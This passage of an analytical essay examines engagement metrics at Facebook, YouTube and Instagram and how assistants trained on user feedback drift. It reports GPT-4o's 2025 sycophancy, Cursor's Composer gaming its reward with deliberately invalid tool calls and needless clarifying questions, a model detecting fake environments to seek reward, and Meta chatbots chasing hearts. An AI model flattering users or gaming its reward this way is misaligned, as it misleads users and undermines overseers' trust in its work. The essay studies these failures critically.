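Facebook first defended its metric and later changed it. In response to the reshare proposal, Zuckerberg protected MSI directly by letting the team try other ways to reduce false content only if interactions did not fall much. When Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions, engagement held steady. Either the system replaced the lost interactions with others, or angry reactions had never contributed much. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by tracking the same users before and after the change to see whether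 their comments moved to other posts.

People outside the company searched most persistently for new routes. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives a short history of the ranking. Facebook favoured likes and clicks in the early 2010s, and clickbait flooded in. It then promoted professional news, and later interaction, which publishers learned to get through outrage. Each time, people who wanted an audience worked out what the new rule rewarded, and Facebook eventually changed the rule. The pressure to adapt did not depend on any particular publisher, since one that refused would lose readers to others that adapted. In that respect it resembles the processes Critch describes.

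### A human goal or nobody's choice

Both histories can be read as people setting explicit goals and using software to pursue them. This reading fits YouTube's billion-hour target well, because managers chose the number, told everyone that it came first, and adjusted their methods until they reached it. It also fits the rise in interactions that Facebook wanted in 2018.

The other reading is that nobody chose the important outcomes. Facebook's managers did not set out to make political debate nastier, and their own analysts objected when it happened. Spanish parties told researchers that they tried to avoid attacks but ended up using what worked. In 2021 Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, noting that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. That is true of divisions in general, but it does not answer the specific complaint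 that the ranking formula rewarded parties for attacking one another.

The link-cutting test supports a mixture of the two. Hostility was a means for the parties, who would have had less reason to attack if attacks had stopped attracting comments. For Facebook, it was a by-product of seeking interactions, because friendly comments would have earned the same points. But by April 2020 Facebook's leaders had been told about the hostility and had turned down a wider fix that might have reduced it. After that, it is hard to say that nobody chose the hostility, even though nobody wanted it for its own sake.

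It would also be useful to check whether the Polish party's posts became milder after Facebook reduced the reward for reshared political content. If they did, the formula had been keeping them negative. If they stayed at 80 percent negative, the party or its followers had acquired a habit that no longer depended on the formula.

### Time targets in court

Lawsuits over young people's use of social media have since produced evidence about time targets at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*, a 2016 email shown to a court in Oakland gives Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that in Los Angeles a lawyer presented internal goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, although its minimum age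 is 13.

Zuckerberg said in a deposition that time spent had been one of the company's major engagement goals, but that the company had focused on other metrics from some point in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *'That's not what we're trying to do'*). But lawyers in Los Angeles showed jurors later "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Zuckerberg calls time a "proxy" for whether people find the service valuable, and distinguishes this from asking a team to increase it (Daily Journal, 2026, *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*).

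Whether a number is a target or a forecast depends on what people do when results fall short of it. At YouTube, managers reordered projects when the graph lagged. If Instagram's managers did the same whenever use fell below a milestone, then the milestones worked as targets, whatever the company called them. If they only recorded the shortfall, the milestones were forecasts.

Executives at both companies have also denied that their software is designed to maximize the time users spend on it. Goodrow testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time", according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). MLex (2026) quotes Tessa Lyons, a vice president at Instagram, as saying that its algorithm "is not tuned to maximize time spent". Her statement could be correct and still leave the main issue open, because it describes the ranking algorithm, while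 milestones belong to the organisational loop.

The jury in Los Angeles held both companies liable in March 2026 for harming a young woman through addictive design, and in June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The verdict concerns harm and responsibility, so it doesn't settle whether the milestones were targets.

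Meta's August 2026 settlement with a group of states could provide a better test, because it would close one route directly. For users under 18, the terms include a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift, and the option of a feed that is not personalised (Michigan Public, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office says an independent auditor would oversee compliance if the court approved the deal.

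The limit would leave plenty of room for growth. A teenager who now spends 40 minutes a day on Instagram could double that without reaching it, and Meta could also attract more teenagers or earn more from each minute. If heavy users' time fell and other teenagers' time rose until the total recovered, that would be evidence of goal-seeking, especially if the company had redirected its work to make it happen. Teenagers who reach the limit may switch to rival apps, which complicates the comparison. The settlement partly addresses this. According to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Meta would release about 30 percent of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopted similar protections, including a daily limit of one hour.

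## Assistants trained on user feedback: GPT-4o and Cursor

Chatbots and coding assistants now learn from their users' reactions too. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, retrains its coding assistant Composer on live use. In March 2026 it described two ways Composer had learned to avoid penalties.

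| Loop | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Composer, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Earlier messages and stored memories affect the next answer | The programmer's messages and files affect the next step |
| Retraining | Five major updates in about a year, the April one partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | A new version as often as every five hours, trained on users' responses |
| Organisational | Staff choose reward signals, run A/B tests, and launch or withdraw versions | Staff write the reward, watch for side effects and repair it |

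At its fastest, Cursor's retraining loop turns about 350 times as often as OpenAI's did, though each turn probably changes the model much less.

### Changes that passed separately and failed together

The fullest official account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the training program makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Staff decide which signals to use and how much each counts. For the April update, they added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but this feedback can also favour agreeable answers. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which carries information from a person's earlier conversations into new ones.

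Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a frank answer earns 3 points more reward than a flattering one, that each of three changes narrows this gap by 1.2 points, and that the odds of a flattering answer are e raised to the power of its reward minus the frank answer's. Flattery then starts at 5 percent of answers, and any one change raises it to 14 percent. Adding up the three separate increases would predict 33 percent, but the three changes together raise it to 65 percent, because the third has a much larger effect once the first two have nearly closed the gap.

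OpenAI found that memory, which is part of the inference loop, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. This could happen if a user describes a grand theory, the model praises it, and in a later conversation the model treats the theory as established.

### A launch that passed its tests

Separate testing explains how the fault entered the model, but OpenAI also tested the combined version before launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. Managers launched the update because of the users' response, a decision that OpenAI now calls wrong.

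Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail about that decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH did best in A/B tests. People preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees.

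Return visits mattered because OpenAI had started measuring them. In early 2023 it hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, says this was controversial among colleagues who cared about research. By April 2025 the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success. Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

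Two loops therefore contributed to the fault. Retraining with a reward that people had chosen made the model more flattering, and the launch process then selected a flattering version from several candidates. That selection could have favoured flattery even if nobody had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, since an outer loop can select for behaviour that training does not reward. After investigating, however, OpenAI attributed the fault to the training, which had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

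The correction came from people. ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This altered the inference loop within hours without changing the weights. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. More retraining on the same signal would probably not have fixed the problem, because many users still approved of the flattery.

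### Whether a longer test would have helped

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

This explanation is incomplete, because the complaints arrived within two days, sooner than most A/B tests end. The critics could compare answers given to different people, which a thumbs-up on a single answer does not record. Someone who receives one warm answer may be pleased with it and become suspicious only after learning that everybody gets the same praise. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

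Return visits also cover a longer period than a thumbs-up does, and HH did well on both measures. A longer test of return visits might have favoured HH even more. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with MIT, 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Perhaps people who were already struggling used it more, but either way, frequent use is poor evidence that a chatbot is doing someone good.

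Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 70 people in a test group of 100,000. If a new version raised the number to 105, average satisfaction would hardly change. A test of that size could detect the increase only if someone counted the cases, and in the spring OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

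Some of the problem predated HH. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that was also too flattering. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The organisational loop thus removed the most obvious flattery in a few days, but the default model became less validating only in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

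### A new version every five hours

Cursor had already trained one product, Tab, on live use. Tab suggests a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor released new versions throughout the day, trained on which suggestions people accepted or rejected. Composer does larger jobs, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the training cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor first collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people's interactions with the current version. It turns the users' responses into reward signals, calculates how to change all the model's weights, and runs the new version through a set of coding tests. If there is no significant regression, the new version goes live. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

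Releases are quick because training works best on data from the same version of the model that is being updated. A quick release keeps the data and the model matched, or nearly so. Older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with matched data, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

Cursor uses real people because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Models can also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, a Cursor researcher interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, said that a model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward.

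In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. The post gives no margins of error. The first figure should also be read alongside the total number of edits kept, because an assistant can raise the share that people keep by attempting fewer hard edits. For example, people might keep 90 percent of edits on 60 easy tasks and 40 percent on 40 hard ones. An assistant that makes one edit per task would then have 70 of its 100 edits kept. One that avoids the hard tasks would have 90 percent of its edits kept, but only 54 in total. Nothing suggests that Cursor's gain arose this way, but Composer did at one point start avoiding risky edits.

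### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer issues tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which a call was invalid. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a successful attempt receives a reward of +1 and a failed one −1. On a task with a 20 percent chance of success, an honest attempt receives −0.6 on average, while a broken call receives no reward because the example is discarded. The discarded example cannot directly reinforce anything, but each penalty for an honest failure makes honest attempts at that kind of task slightly less likely, which makes the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call then receives −1, which is worse than the average reward for any attempt with some chance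 of success.

The other exploit was harder to repair. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in the reward function, nothing reversed this incentive, and editing rates would have fallen sharply if nobody had intervened. Staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour.

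They could not simply have penalised every question as they did broken calls, because a question is the right response to an ambiguous request. Someone has to judge how many questions are too many. Under the scoring above, a penalty of 0.5 for every question would favour attempting any edit with more than a 25 percent chance of success, including many that the user would rather have been asked about.

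### Why the fast loop needs slow supervision

Automatic tests before each release can miss a gradual decline. If every version made 1 percent fewer edits than the one before, a check that allowed a 2 percent drop between versions would pass all of them. At one version every five hours, editing would fall by 28 percent in a week and 77 percent in a month. A person looking at a graph of the past month would notice the decline at once, and a program that compared each version with a fixed earlier one would also detect it.

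The difference in speed helps the people who write the reward. If the model largely adapts to a reward within days, staff can see in a weekly review what that reward actually encourages, but by then users have spent days with the result. An ordinary week-long A/B test could span more than 30 versions, so it can evaluate the training method but not each release.

Together, the two loops resemble Ashby's double feedback, with the editing rate as one of the essential variables. Cursor's staff can work out why the old reward failed, so their search for a new one is not random, as it is for the homeostat's switches.

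Researchers have begun to automate some of this slower correction. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), for instance, trains a model against a stand-in for an expert's judgment, and refreshes the stand-in every few hundred training steps with an expert model's grades of the latest answers. This should catch a new exploit sooner, provided the expert model recognises it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses no reward. It extracts written lessons from a model's experience in use and trains them into the weights. Staff would then have no reward function to repair and would presumably have to inspect the lessons instead.

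Cursor plans to have assistants work alone on longer tasks, which will slow the feedback. Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, but feedback on a longer task may take several hours to arrive. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work. If a reaction takes ten hours, it will apply to a model two versions out of date, so Cursor may have to release new versions less often or train on data that matches the current model less closely.

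### Do real users make cheating harder?

Cursor argues that live training makes cheating a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users object when the code doesn't work, so each attempted cheat in effect becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues say that improving the reward improves the model, provided that the reward "truly captures what users want".

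That condition matters most, and it failed in both of Cursor's examples. Broken tool calls and needless questions wasted programmers' time, but the broken calls never reached training and the questions carried no penalty, so the reward did not record the users' annoyance. Staff discovered the second exploit by watching the editing rate. The condition failed differently with GPT-4o, because many users liked the behaviour and the reward recorded their approval.

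Cursor also found unexpected cheating in simulated training, when it trained the later Composer 2.5 partly on tasks that required rebuilding a deleted feature until automatic tests passed. Cursor has caught exploits in both settings, so these examples do not show which is safer.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a related question with small language models and simulated users. Each model worked on 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge accepted as successful. In a simulated shop where customers knew whether they had got the right product, the score of a model that learned from the true outcomes rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

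Learning from customers' words was riskier. One judge scored "thank you so much for trying to help me!" as full approval, although the customer was giving up and leaving. Three of the five models trained with this judge collapsed after their first night of training and never recovered. They stopped completing purchases, so nearly all their later lessons were failures. An improved judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models trained with it scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, but they found only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22.

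In a second setting, customers asked an agent to change bookings or orders but could not see the company's database. The judge correctly recognised their thanks, but 80 percent of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days of learning from customers, the larger model's completion rate on test tasks fell from 23 percent to 4 percent. The rate also fell when the model learned from true outcomes, to 13 percent, and with three runs of each, the difference between 4 and 13 percent was not statistically significant. The difference was clear only on airline tasks, where the models that learned from true outcomes ended up completing 35 percent and those that learned from customers completed 2 percent.

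These models were far smaller than GPT-4o or Composer, and no real people took part. The experiment still identifies a limit that better interpretation of feedback cannot remove, because a user's reaction cannot contain information the user didn't have. Cursor's users can judge what they are given better than the airline customers could, because programmers can run their code. But they may keep an edit with a hidden security flaw just as readily as a sound one.

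### Hearts, goodbyes and engagement

Meta has published two accounts of training chatbots on live user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose it partly because it correlated with return visits. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. This correlation does not mean that a model that collects more hearts will keep more users.

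They trained one model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety. With a small weight on hearts, the rate of hearts in a live test rose by 9.7 percent, and with three times that weight it rose by 28 percent. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the larger gain is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. People often leave hearts at the end of a conversation, and models trained too hard on this reward began to repeat closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

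Users may approve of a goodbye that ends the conversation, so a company that wants longer conversations has a reason to limit the pursuit of approval. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *CharacterFlywheel*. They built the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of raising engagement. They released eight versions between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025 and compared them with the existing model in seven-day A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much users interacted with them.

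Because engagement is too indirect to train on, the team used reward models that predicted which answers people would prefer. The model trained on user traffic gave version 12 a preference rate of 70.7 percent over its predecessor, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent, yet the amount of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, gave version 12 a rate of only 43.7 percent, which would have been a warning. The team now treats a large gap between the two models' rates as a danger sign and keeps the preference rate below 65 percent. Versions 13 to 15 raised engagement again.

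Nie and colleagues also decided against using thumbs-up predictions as a direct reward. As with hearts, people tend to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They rarely give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, so such a reward would teach a model to ask too few of these questions, whereas Composer asked too many.

Some faults come from the inference loop rather than the reward. When the team hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

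### Seeking approval or seeking use

By the link-cutting test, GPT-4o's training process pursued approval as a goal. If flattering answers had stopped earning thumbs-up, the added signal would have stopped favouring them, but the finished model would have kept flattering people until someone retrained or replaced it.

OpenAI as a whole was more willing to give up approval. In April 2025 it withdrew the version that users had preferred and returned to more often, and in August it replaced the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating. The evidence that it sought more use is stronger. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and that competition had never been stronger. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Also in October,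 Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and the company let people choose a friendlier personality.

This looks like a goal that remained after one way of meeting it was lost and led people to look for others, as YouTube's watch-time target did. But it is a single episode, and OpenAI itself stopped using the old method. A company can also meet a growth target by making its product more useful, and OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that return visits show ChatGPT is worth coming back to.

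Meta more clearly put engagement ahead of approval. When predicted approval rose and engagement fell, the team capped predicted approval, and engagement recovered. The training runs, tests and launches together pursued engagement, with approval as a means to it.

Cursor's retraining process found more than one way to avoid a bad score, as one would expect of a system that seeks reward. The staff worked against it by treating the drop in editing as a fault and rewriting the reward, even though the model was receiving fewer penalties. It is harder to tell what goal the company's loops pursue together, because the known repairs all protected useful work that would also keep customers. A better test would be a change that helped programmers but led them to use Composer less.

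OpenAI has made a commitment that would allow a similar test. It now says it will block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good. If it holds back a version that raises daily use because that version flatters people, return visits no longer ultimately determine which versions are launched.
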